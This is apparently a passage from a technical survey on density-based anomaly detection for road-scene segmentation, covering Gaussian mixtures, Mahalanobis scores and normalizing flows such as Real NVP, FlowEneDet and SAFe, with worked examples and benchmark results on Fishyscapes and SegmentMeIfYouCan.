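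A *Gaussian mixture* gives each class several Gaussians, called components, and takes a weighted sum of their densities. With one component at −5 and one at +5, the object at 0 is five standard deviations from both. Its negative log-density is 13.4, compared with 2.5 under the single Gaussian. The usual fitting procedure starts from a rough guess, then repeatedly computes how likely each vector is to belong to each component and re-estimates the components from the vectors weighted by those probabilities. The result depends on the starting guess and on the number of components, which the user has to choose.

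More components also mean more parameters. Postels and colleagues limited this by making all components of a class share one covariance matrix, so each extra component adds only a mean and a weight. Of the settings they tried on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, two components per class gave the best AP. Two is not many for a class such as building, and a shared covariance cannot describe both a tight group and a loose one. *PixOOD*, as described above, does better with hundreds of prototypes per class than with a single mean.

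All these models are fitted to features that the segmenter has already learned, and its training was not designed to make those features Gaussian. GMMSeg, a later method, learns its Gaussian mixtures while the segmenter trains.

### Results from 2019 to 2021

The per-pixel results for this family are now mainly of historical interest, because most come from convolutional networks trained on Cityscapes, and detectors that use DINOv2 features have since done far better.

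Angus and colleagues tested their position-specific model on the segmenter PSPNet with two datasets, mixing the images from each with Cityscapes images. The first, SUN, contains 908 kinds of scene. They treated pixels of Cityscapes classes as normal, excluded ambiguous labels, and treated everything else as anomalous. For a narrower test, they used IDD, the India Driving Dataset, with cars as the normal class and auto-rickshaws as the anomaly. On SUN, the Mahalanobis distance beat both softmax confidence and ODIN, a variant of softmax confidence that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. On IDD, the Mahalanobis distance came last of the three. ODIN had an advantage in both tests because they tuned its constant on held-out anomalous images.

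A likely explanation is that most anomalous pixels in the SUN test come from pictures that look nothing like Cityscapes, so a detector can do well by giving every pixel in an unfamiliar picture a high score. On IDD, the detector has to separate auto-rickshaws from cars on the same Indian roads, and those cars may also be far from the class means fitted on Cityscapes.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether low density marks the pixels that a DeepLabv3+ segmenter gets wrong on Pascal VOC. They did not test anomaly detection, and the images have no labelled anomalies because everything outside the 20 object classes is background. They used a threshold to divide predictions into certain and uncertain ones, then measured how many of the certain predictions were right, how many of the wrong predictions were uncertain, and how many of all pixels were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.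 On all three measures, density did better than softmax entropy, random dropout or three separately trained networks at most thresholds.

Postels and colleagues got a different result for misclassified pixels on Cityscapes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance. The density of their Gaussian mixtures reached 70%, compared with 94% for softmax entropy. The datasets and measures differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a density score will also find misclassified pixels.

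Postels and colleagues fitted their mixtures to the 256 features of DeepLabv3+'s last layer before the logits, using 100,000 of the 22 million available vectors. They took the classes from the network's own predictions instead of human labels. On Fishyscapes, apparently its Lost and Found set, the density had an AP of 3.1% and an FPR95 of 24%, compared with 2.9% and 45% for softmax entropy and 9.8% and 38% for random dropout. The density nearly halved softmax entropy's FPR95 but barely changed AP. They note that anomalous objects did have low density, but so did many other parts of the images, including an uncommon street surface. Like Blum and colleagues, they could not tell whether the cause was a poor fit or *feature collapse*, in which unfamiliar and familiar objects merge in the features.

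Their method failed more severely in experiments on whole images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether density could pick out pictures of house numbers. With features from three earlier layers, AUROC was between 3% and 9%, so the house numbers nearly always scored as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. With features from the final layer, it was 74%. Anomalies can therefore have high density even when they have nothing in common with the training data.

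The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark by Chan and colleagues has the widest per-pixel comparison. They fitted Gaussians to features from a segmenter's second-to-last layer. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Softmax AP | Softmax FPR95 | Mahalanobis AP | Mahalanobis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 5.6 | 40.5 | 32.9 | 8.7 |
| Lost and Found test, without known classes | 30.1 | 33.2 | 55.0 | 12.9 |
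| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 20.0 | 87.0 |

The advantage is large on the two sets with a Cityscapes-like camera, smaller on RoadObstacle21 with its varied road surfaces, and reversed on the web images of RoadAnomaly21. The AP there is 20%, not far above the 14% that random scores would get. Chan and colleagues attribute this weak result to the change in surroundings, as they do for the normalizing flow.

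Even the gain on RoadObstacle21 disappears when counting obstacles instead of pixels. Chan and colleagues set each method's threshold at its best balance of precision and recall, and counted an obstacle as found if its overlap with the flagged area exceeded 25%. The Mahalanobis distance missed 293 of 388 obstacles, compared with 255 for softmax confidence, although it raised fewer false alarms (1,101 compared with 1,494).

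Removing known classes from the Lost and Found test also affects the results. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) used the full test set, where children and bicycles count as hazards. The Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 48% and an FPR95 of 27%, roughly twice its false-alarm rate in the table. Softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 32%, almost the same as in the table. A Gaussian fitted to Cityscapes pedestrians should give a child a low anomaly score, and the full test counts that as a miss. On 30 Fishyscapes images with pasted objects, the Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 55%, compared with 17% for softmax confidence. Retraining the segmenter with outlier exposure raised AP to 81%.

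### Rescaling features to unit length

More recent work on whole images suggests that part of the trouble with Gaussians comes from the lengths of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, start from a property of Gaussians in many dimensions: nearly all their vectors have about the same length. For a class with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared length is

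$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\boldsymbol\mu\|^2,$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 32, give or take 0.7. Müller and Hein found much larger variation in the features of several strong image classifiers, both within classes and between them.

The length of a vector then affects its score whatever the image contains. If a vector points in exactly the same direction as its class mean but is $k$ times as long, its squared distance from the mean is

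$$(k-1)^2\, \boldsymbol\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \boldsymbol\mu.$$

For a mean 20 standard deviations from the origin, making the vector 20% longer adds 0.04 × 400 = 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In one of the classifiers, SwinV2-B, long vectors consistently got high anomaly scores and short ones low scores, for normal and unfamiliar images alike, so the detector missed unfamiliar images with short vectors. This may also explain why Mahalanobis detectors often miss plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

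The remedy is to divide every vector by its length, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} / \|\mathbf{x}\|$, before computing the means and covariance, and to do the same to each test vector. The rest of the method is unchanged, and all classes still share a single covariance matrix. In most of the models that Müller and Hein examined, normalization also makes the class variances more alike, which better matches the assumption behind a shared matrix.

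Across 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet and five sets of unfamiliar images, rescaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the classifiers. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a set whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes, the rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, and their feature vectors already varied in length about as much as expected under a Gaussian. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, see these results as a sign that the Mahalanobis principle was sound but the raw features did not suit it.

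Müller and Hein tested the method on whole-image classification, not per pixel. It would be easy to apply to each location in a feature map, but the size of the gain is hard to predict because a segmenter has 19 classes instead of 1,000 and its features come from a network with a different training objective. A check based on the formula for the average squared length needs little computation and no anomalies. It compares the lengths of normal vectors in each class with those of samples drawn from the fitted Gaussian. If the real lengths vary much more, rescaling is worth trying.

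*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) starts from the rescaled distance and adds the variance of a vector's distances to all the classes. A normal image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, for example at squared distances of 20, 300, 310 and 290, while an unfamiliar one may be moderately far from all of them, at 120, 180, 190 and 170. The variance is much higher for the normal image. Adding it improved on the other Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, again with whole images. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which for 19 classes is possible in as few as 18 dimensions. Road scenes may still not fit this assumption, because a network is likely to place car near truck and rider near person. An ordinary truck would then be close to two classes.

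## Fitting a normalizing flow to frozen features

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that converts the feature vectors of normal images into vectors that follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. It can fit feature vectors that don't form elliptical clouds, and it doesn't require choosing the number of Gaussians. In 2019, Blum and colleagues fitted flows to a segmenter's features and got poor results on real photographs. A detector from 2026 does far better with the same basic mathematics.

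### The formula, and one layer by hand

In this section, $\mathbf{z}$ stands for a feature vector instead of the logits, and $\mathbf{u} = f(\mathbf{z})$ is the vector that the flow turns it into. A one-dimensional example is $u = z/2$, which squeezes an interval of length 2 into one of length 1. The interval contains the same probability before and after, so the density at $z$ is half the density at $u$. In any number of dimensions, the *change-of-variables formula* is

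$$\ln p(\mathbf{z}) = \ln \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{u};\, \mathbf{0}, I) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial \mathbf{z}}\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of $\mathbf{u}$ under the standard Gaussian, which is highest at the origin. The second is the volume term, which measures how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around $\mathbf{z}$.

For an arbitrary function of 256 features, computing this determinant takes millions of operations per vector. The *affine coupling layer* makes it cheap. It splits the vector into two parts, copies the first, and shifts and rescales the second:

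$$\mathbf{u}_a = \mathbf{z}_a, \qquad \mathbf{u}_b = \frac{\mathbf{z}_b - t(\mathbf{z}_a)}{s(\mathbf{z}_a)}.$$

A small neural network computes the shift $t$ and the positive scale $s$ from the first part. This network can be arbitrarily complicated, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting the network. Given $\mathbf{u}$, one takes $\mathbf{z}_a$ directly from the copied part, computes $t$ and $s$ again, and gets $\mathbf{z}_b = s\,\mathbf{u}_b + t$. The copied part doesn't depend on $\mathbf{z}_b$, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The volume term is therefore $-\sum_i \ln s_i$. Many papers write the same operation as a multiplication by $e^{s}$.

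Take $\mathbf{z} = (1, 3)$ and suppose that, for a first value of 1, the network gives a shift of 2 and a scale of 2. Then $\mathbf{u} = (1, (3-2)/2) = (1, 0.5)$, and

$$\ln p(\mathbf{z}) = -\ln 2\pi - \tfrac12(1^2 + 0.5^2) - \ln 2 = -1.84 - 0.625 - 0.69 \approx -3.16.$$

The vector (1, 9) has the same first value, so it gets the same shift and scale. It becomes (1, 3.5), and its log-density is −1.84 − 6.625 − 0.69, or about −9.16. Its density is about 400 times lower.

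The network can give a different shift and scale for a different first value. If it gives a shift of −4 and a scale of 0.5 when the first value is −1, the vector (−1, 3) becomes (−1, 14), with a log-density of about −99.6. A second value of 3 is therefore ordinary when the first value is 1 but extremely improbable when it is −1. A single layer models the second part as Gaussian given the first, with a mean that can follow any curve. Real flows stack many layers and reorder the features between them so that every feature gets transformed. The layers' volume terms add up.

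Training adjusts the small networks to minimise the average of $-\ln p(\mathbf{z})$ over the training vectors. Total probability is always one, so a flow that raises the density in some places must lower it in others. The training loss depends only on the density at the training vectors, so it doesn't determine where the density falls.

The result is also a density rather than a probability, so it depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all 256 features by 10 lowers every log-density by 256 × ln 10, or about 589, without changing which vectors are unusual. Scores from two flows are therefore not comparable without a common scale.

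### The 2019 Fishyscapes detector

Blum and colleagues used Real NVP, a standard flow made of affine coupling layers, with 32 steps. Each step has a coupling layer, a batch normalization that rescales the features, and a fixed random permutation that reorders them. The coupling layers start out as identity functions, so the flow initially barely changes the features.

They held back 2,000 of the 22 million Cityscapes vectors from a stride-16 layer for validation and testing, and trained on the rest for 200,000 iterations using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. If they drew the 2,000 vectors at random, nearly all of them have close neighbours from the same image in the training set, which would make them a weak check against overfitting.

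One flow gives one score map. To combine several layers, Blum and colleagues subtracted each layer's average training score. With $N(\mathbf{z})$ for the negative log-density of a vector, the centred score at layer $l$ is

$$\bar N_l(\mathbf{z}) = N_l(\mathbf{z}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_l(\mathbf{z}_i),$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ training vectors. For a Gaussian, this equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance minus half the number of dimensions.

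The centred maps can be merged in two ways. The first takes the minimum, so a pixel gets a high score only if its features are improbable in every layer. This keeps normal content that is rare in one layer from scoring high. The second takes a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression fitted to a small validation set that contains labelled anomalies.

Centring a layer's scores removes their offset but doesn't change their spread. Suppose the average training score is −900 in layer A and 200 in layer B, and a location scores −880 in A and 205 in B. Its centred scores are 20 and 5. If normal scores typically vary by 30 in layer A and 2 in layer B, the 20 is unremarkable and the 5 is more suspicious. The regression can correct for this difference in spread through its weights, but taking the minimum can't.

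They also adjusted each image slightly before scoring it, using the gradient of the average score with respect to the pixels. In their test, this step raised AP on Fishyscapes Static from 52.5% to 55.4%.

The next table gives results, in percent, on the hidden test sets. Fishyscapes Web is another set of Cityscapes images with pasted objects. Blum and colleagues collected the objects from the internet and planned to replace them every three months.

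| Score | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Static AP | FPR95 | Web, March AP | FPR95 | Web, June AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 17.7 | 33.6 | 17.8 | 38.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, one layer | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 13.7 | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| Flow, one layer | 3.0 | 32.9 | 40.9 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 |
| Flows, logistic regression | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 73.2 | 6.0 | 40.4 | 26.5 |
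| Flows, minimum | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 78.9 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 47.1 |

With one layer each, the flow beats the nearest-neighbour method only on the March images. The flows' lead comes from combining layers, which Blum and colleagues didn't do for nearest neighbours because the searches were too slow. The single-layer results therefore don't support their conclusion that flows beat nearest neighbours on every dataset and so capture the distribution better.

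AP is around 60% on Static but below 5% on Lost and Found. Anomalies are rarer in Lost and Found, which explains much of the drop but not all of it. As a rough guide, a precision of 62% on Static would fall to about 17% on Lost and Found with the same error rates.

Off-road surroundings seem to account for much of the rest. The original Lost and Found labels cover only the road and the objects on it, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark also has a test on Lost and Found images. *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* lists an AP of 61.7% and an FPR95 of 10.4% for the 2019 flows on that test. Restricting the test to the road also makes anomalies a larger share of the pixels, but this doesn't affect FPR95, which is less than a quarter of the 47.2% in the table. As Blum and colleagues point out, a plain road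 surface and an object on it are easy to tell apart, while buildings and street clutter are harder. On RoadObstacle21, which has more varied road surfaces, the flows' AP is only 0.8%.

The two Web columns point to another weakness. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues made the pasted objects blend in better by adding motion blur and depth blur and bringing their colours closer to the background. The minimum score's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the AP of softmax confidence barely changed. The objects themselves also changed, but the drop suggests that the flows were partly detecting traces of the pasting.

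### Why a flow can rate anomalies as probable

Flows had a bad reputation for anomaly detection before anyone tried them on road scenes. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow for images, on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and compared its densities on CIFAR-10 test images and pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that gap amounts to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density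 to CIFAR-10.

Part of the explanation is that, in many dimensions, a vector can have high density without being typical. Suppose normal vectors follow a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions, and anomalous ones have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average of $\tfrac12\|\mathbf{u}\|^2$ is 128 for the normal vectors, with a standard deviation of about 11, and only 32 for the anomalous ones. The anomalies therefore score as far more normal than the normal vectors, although the Gaussian almost never produces a vector that close to its centre.

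Nalisnick and colleagues found roughly this relation between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, which have similar average pixel values but lower variance in all three colour channels. For flows whose volume term is the same for every image, they derived an approximation that predicts the house numbers' higher density from the variances alone, whatever the flow's learned weights. They also raised the density of images just by making them greyer. The counterpart in feature space would be an object with unusually short feature vectors, the problem Müller and Hein found with Mahalanobis distances.

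*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what coupling layers learn. In the notation used here, dividing by a small scale $s$ makes the volume term large, but this raises the likelihood only if the shift $t$ is already close to $\mathbf{z}_b$. Otherwise $\mathbf{u}_b$ ends up far from the origin. Training therefore pushes each layer to predict half of the image from the other half. With a checkerboard split, the easiest way to do this is to copy the colour of neighbouring pixels, which works equally well on images of digits and shirts.

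Splitting the image into top and bottom halves doesn't fully prevent this. The first coupling layer learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second used it to reconstruct the top, even for unfamiliar images. Restricting the capacity of the small networks helped. A flow trained on clothing images then gave handwritten digits a lower density than clothing, but one trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

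They also proved that maximum-likelihood training can't rule out such failures. One can leave any fitted density unchanged in tiny balls around the training points and move the remaining probability into small balls around any other points. The training loss stays the same, but those other points can have arbitrarily high density. The architecture and the training procedure determine which of these solutions with equal loss the model reaches.

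Training a flow against known anomalies does not ensure that it will detect other kinds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the density of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of celebrity faces. The flow separated these two sets but gave images of house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10 images.

### What changes with features

The shortcut of copying neighbouring pixels works because images are smooth. The entries of a feature vector have no such neighbours, and they carry more information about what the image contains. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a network trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images and house numbers as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 6% with pixels to 73% with features. With celebrity faces as the normal images, it rose from 6% to almost 100%. The smaller number of dimensions doesn't explain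 the improvement, because the images have only 3,072 values.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, studied this approach in more detail, again on whole images. They took the features just before a frozen classifier's final layer, divided each vector by its length, and trained a ten-block Glow flow on them for one pass through the data. The table compares the flow's AUROC, in percent, with that of the best other method they tested. All the other methods use the classifier's logits or softmax.

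| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Flow | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Textures | 98.2 | 90.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 81.8 | 96.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Places | 72.5 | 91.9 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 92.9 | 85.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 92.2 | 90.0 |
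| Swin-T, ImageNet | Places | 77.0 | 80.3 |

The flow is best at recognising images that look nothing like the training data, such as close-ups of textures. It is less reliable on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar subjects. This suggests that, on a road, it would do better on a mattress than on an auto-rickshaw.

Longer training made detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, AUROC was 96.1% after the first pass through the training data and 84.4% after a thousand. The decline began while the fit to held-out normal images was still improving, so it was not ordinary overfitting. The flow was also assigning higher density to the house numbers.

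Tuning a flow by its fit to held-out normal images, as Blum and colleagues suggest, may therefore not give the best detector. But training for a single pass isn't a rule that carries over to road scenes, because a pass over CIFAR-10 gives 50,000 vectors, one per training image, while a pass over Cityscapes gives 22 million.

Dividing the feature vectors by their length raised AUROC with ResNet50 from 87.0% to 98.2% on Textures and from 49.8% to 81.8% on iNaturalist. With Swin-T, it helped on Textures and iNaturalist but slightly hurt results on the other two sets. Cook and colleagues argue that length reflects the classifier's confidence more than the image's content, so a flow fitted to the raw vectors can flag a clear picture of a cat because its vector is unusually long. However, unit-length vectors lie on a sphere, which has no volume, so the density on it can grow without limit, as it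 can with features that are always zero. Short training probably keeps this from causing trouble.

The features mattered more than the type of flow. Real NVP reached 92.1% on house numbers, where two more elaborate flows reached about 97%, but it was the best of the three on CIFAR-100. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, the flow's AUROC on Textures correlated at 0.72 with how tightly the vectors of each class cluster in direction, and at −0.68 with how evenly all the vectors spread over the sphere. How tightly the classes cluster had almost no correlation with classification accuracy, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily provide better features for a flow.

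### A flow on two numbers per pixel

Gudovskiy and colleagues took a different route in 2023 with FlowEneDet. Instead of hundreds of features, its flow models two numbers per location, both computed from the frozen segmenter's logits $\ell_c$. They start from the *free energy*,

$$E = -\ln \sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

$-E$ is 9.0 for the logits 9, 2 and 1 from the road example in the first section, and 2.0 for the unfamiliar object's logits of 2, −5 and −6. Like the max-logit score, energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The flow's two inputs are $-E$ and $\ln(1 - e^{-E})$. As printed, the second is defined only if the exponentials of the logits add up to less than one. For a confident segmenter they add up to far more, so the code presumably rescales the logits first.

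FlowEneDet models more than normal data. Gudovskiy and colleagues label each training pixel positive if the segmenter classified it correctly, and negative if the segmenter misclassified it or the pixel is void. The flow learns to distinguish the two groups, and the anomaly score is the estimated probability that a pixel is negative. Void regions in Cityscapes contain real things outside the 19 classes, so the training data includes something close to anomalies.

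The coupling layers use 7 × 7 convolutions, so the shift and scale at one location also depend on the energies around it. A second version of the detector adds 32 numbers per location, each the average of a group of the segmenter's features. The results below are percentages for the Fishyscapes test sets. Both versions use SegFormer, a transformer-based segmenter, and average their scores over three image sizes.

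| Detector | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Static AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 flows on features, minimum | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 |
| FlowEneDet, energies only | 20.5 | 11.4 | 67.8 | 21.6 |
| FlowEneDet, with averaged features | 50.2 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 32.0 |

The improvement on Lost and Found is large, but the segmenter, the training labels and the averaging over sizes all changed at once. Results on the validation images show more clearly what the flow adds. With a DeepLabv3+ segmenter and no averaging over sizes, the raw energy had an AP of 25.8% and an FPR95 of 32.3% on Lost and Found. The energies-only flow improved these to 37.1% and 11.4%. So a good part of the gain came from using the energy, even without a flow.

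The added features improve results on Lost and Found with SegFormer but worsen them with DeepLabv3+. On Static, they worsen results with both models. Gudovskiy and colleagues suspect that crude averaging loses the information that distinguishes the pasted objects.

The detector adds little running time. With DeepLabv3+, the energies-only version lowers the speed from 4.46 to 4.39 images per second. Averaging over sizes slows the detector much more, from 3.6 to 0.9 images per second for the version with added features on SegFormer.

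### SAFe: three flows that know the classes

In SAFe, Delić and colleagues returned to modeling the density of high-dimensional features, using much better features and training without stand-in anomalies. They fit a separate flow with 16 coupling steps to each of three frozen DINOv3 feature maps, one from the final layer of a vision transformer and one from each of the last two stages of the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

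The main change to the flow itself is that it takes a class label. For each of the 19 classes, training learns a list of numbers called an embedding, and the class affects the flow in three places:

- The small network in each coupling step receives the embedding along with the copied half of the feature vector.
- Inside that network, the embedding determines a factor and an offset for every activation, a technique called FiLM.
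- Each class has its own Gaussian for $\mathbf{u}$, with a learned mean and a learned standard deviation in every direction.

Class labels should help because features of road, sky and car form separate clusters, and a continuous invertible function can't split one Gaussian into several pieces. It can only stretch the space between the clusters until the density there is low, which is hard to learn. With class labels, each class gets its own version of the function and its own target distribution.

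Kim, Baik and Kim object to a single target Gaussian on similar grounds in *SANFlow*, a 2023 detector for factory inspection. They instead predict a variance for each location from the image content, but found it difficult to predict the means as well. SAFe, by contrast, learns a mean for every class.

During training, the class comes from the Cityscapes labels, and only patches that pass the 90% rule count. The class of a new feature vector is unknown, so SAFe evaluates the flow once for each class and adds up the results:

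$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{y=1}^{19} P(y)\, p(\mathbf{z} \mid y),$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. This is the same sum as in the Gaussian case, with a flow in place of each Gaussian. The individual terms also show which class fits best, so the flows can label the image as well. Two maps have 8,192 locations each and the third has 2,048. With 19 classes, that makes about 350,000 flow evaluations per image.

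SAFe then puts the three maps on a common scale by subtracting each map's median score and dividing by the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from that median. Suppose a map's scores are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 200, with the last from an anomaly. The median is 12 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so a new score of 20 becomes 8, which is clearly high. The usual normalization, with a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 75, would turn the same 20 into −0.4. Unlike the centring from 2019, this method also corrects for differences in spread. The medians come from a validation set. The stated reason for using them is that anomalous pixels would distort a mean, so the validation images seem to include anomalies, although the calculation doesn't need their labels.

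The last step enlarges the coarser map and adds the three maps together. A sum can flag a location that stands out strongly in only one map, which the minimum would miss. The published formulas apply these steps to the density itself, but densities in hundreds of dimensions differ by enormous factors, so the code presumably works with their logarithms.

Delić and colleagues tested these choices on the same three datasets they had used to test their choice of network, and again averaged the results. The class-conditioning figures appear to come from a single flow on the last ConvNeXt stage, since the full version's result matches that flow's.

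| Class information | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| All except the embedding as input | 67.5 | 8.1 |
| All except FiLM | 67.4 | 8.4 |
| All except the class Gaussians | 68.1 | 8.2 |
| All three | 68.7 | 7.8 |

Class information adds 10.7 points of AP but lowers FPR95 by only one point. Any two of the three mechanisms give nearly the whole gain, so they largely duplicate each other, although Delić and colleagues say that each helps independently. The embedding has to be learned. Replacing it with a fixed code for each class lowered AP to 64.9%.

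The small networks use gated layers, which multiply one set of activations by a function of another. Replacing these layers with an ordinary network also lowered AP, from 68.7% to 64.7%. Using 12 coupling steps instead of 16 reduced AP less, to 66.5%.

Combining feature maps brought a further gain.

| Feature maps | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, last layer | 77.5 | 3.4 |
| Transformer, layers 17 and 23 | 77.2 | 3.9 |
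| ConvNeXt, last stage | 68.7 | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt, last two stages | 75.9 | 4.8 |
| Transformer, last layer, and ConvNeXt, last two stages | 82.5 | 3.4 |

Adding a second ConvNeXt stage helps a lot, but adding a second transformer layer doesn't help. Delić and colleagues attribute this to how much of the image affects each feature. In a convolutional network, that area grows from stage to stage, so two stages contain different information. In a transformer, every patch draws on the whole image from the start. Combining all three maps improves AP by 5 points over the best single map, but FPR95 stays at 3.4%, so combining them doesn't reduce false alarms at the threshold needed to catch the hardest objects.

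AP varies widely between the datasets. The three fused flows reach 97.5% on Static, 89.7% on Road Anomaly and 60.4% on Lost and Found. On the same 100 Lost and Found images, the best single-layer flow from 2019 reached 2.8%. Better features must account for much of that progress, because a flow on DINOv3 features averages 58.0% over the three datasets even without class labels. Delić and colleagues compared their design options on these same images, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

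SAFe is also large and slow. Its flows have 258 million parameters, and it takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on an A6000 graphics card. A later step that groups pixels into object masks takes three quarters of that time. The remaining 1.9 seconds is still several times as long as FlowEneDet, without averaging over sizes, takes for segmentation and detection together on the same type of card.

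### One location at a time, or the whole map

SAFe's flows, like those from 2019, score every location separately. The feature vectors carry some context, but two neighbouring locations on the same crate can still get very different scores.

The alternative is to fit a flow to the whole feature map. *FastFlow* (2021), written for industrial inspection, argues that flattening a map into separate vectors loses the spatial relations between them. A flow over the map typically computes its shifts and scales with convolutions, so each location's score depends on how well its features fit those around it. FlowEneDet gives some evidence that this context helps. In the version with averaged features, widening the convolutions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised AP on the Lost and Found validation images from 52.0% to 56.1% and lowered FPR95 from 6.9% to 3.9%, but the energies-only version didn't benefit.

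Modelling the whole map has two drawbacks for road scenes. The first is that there are far fewer training examples. A flow for single locations is trained on 22 million vectors of perhaps 1,024 numbers each, whereas a flow for whole maps is trained on 2,975 examples of 8.4 million numbers each. Convolutions reduce the problem by using the same weights at every location, but the training images still contain far fewer distinct street layouts than distinct patches.

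The second drawback is that a flow with access to neighbouring feature vectors may learn to predict each vector from those next to it, because neighbouring vectors resemble each other much as neighbouring pixels do. The inside of a large sofa would then be easy to predict from the rest of the sofa and could get a low anomaly score. This is a conjecture based on the work of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose experiments were on pixels.

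Delić and colleagues fit the flow to features at single locations because this takes less computation and works at any image resolution. They describe flows over the whole feature map as tied to one size. SAFe's mask step later restores consistency within objects.

Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka (2021) also address industrial inspection in *CFLOW-AD*. Their flow processes one location at a time, but its coupling layers also receive a code for the position in the image. They report a model ten times smaller and faster than the previous best. Position is informative when every photograph shows the same part from the same angle. On the road, conditioning on position carries the same risk as fitting a separate Gaussian mean at every position.

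For road scenes, the two kinds of flow have only been compared indirectly. FastFlow does worse on DINOv2 features than the single-location flow of Delić and colleagues, but this doesn't show which kind is better, because the two tests used different versions of DINOv2 and only one of the flows had class labels. Modelling the whole map can't be the only reason FastFlow does worse, because FlowCLAS, which Delić and colleagues also class as a flow over the whole map, beats FastFlow on the same features. Lee and colleagues attribute FlowCLAS's advantage to its contrastive training with pasted objects.

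## Training the density model together with the segmenter

All the density models so far are fitted to fixed features. Training the segmenter and the density model together could produce features that suit the density model better. The obvious way is to add the average negative log-density to the segmenter's loss, but the network can then lower its loss without getting better at detecting anomalies.

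### Why shrinking the features lowers the loss

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a feature vector with $d$ numbers, and let $p$ be a density fitted to the normal vectors. Suppose the network changes so that it outputs $a\mathbf{z}$ instead, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The same probability now fills a volume $a^d$ times the old one, so a refitted model gives

$$\ln p_a(a\mathbf{z}) = \ln p(\mathbf{z}) - d \ln a.$$

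With 256 features and $a = 1/2$, the log-density rises by 256 × ln 2, or about 177 nats (units of natural logarithm), at every location. Vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions have an average negative log-density of 363. Two halvings reduce this to about 8 and a third to −169, and there is no lower limit. The vectors of unknown objects shrink by the same factor, so their scores also fall by 177, and the pixel ranking, AP and FPR95 don't change.

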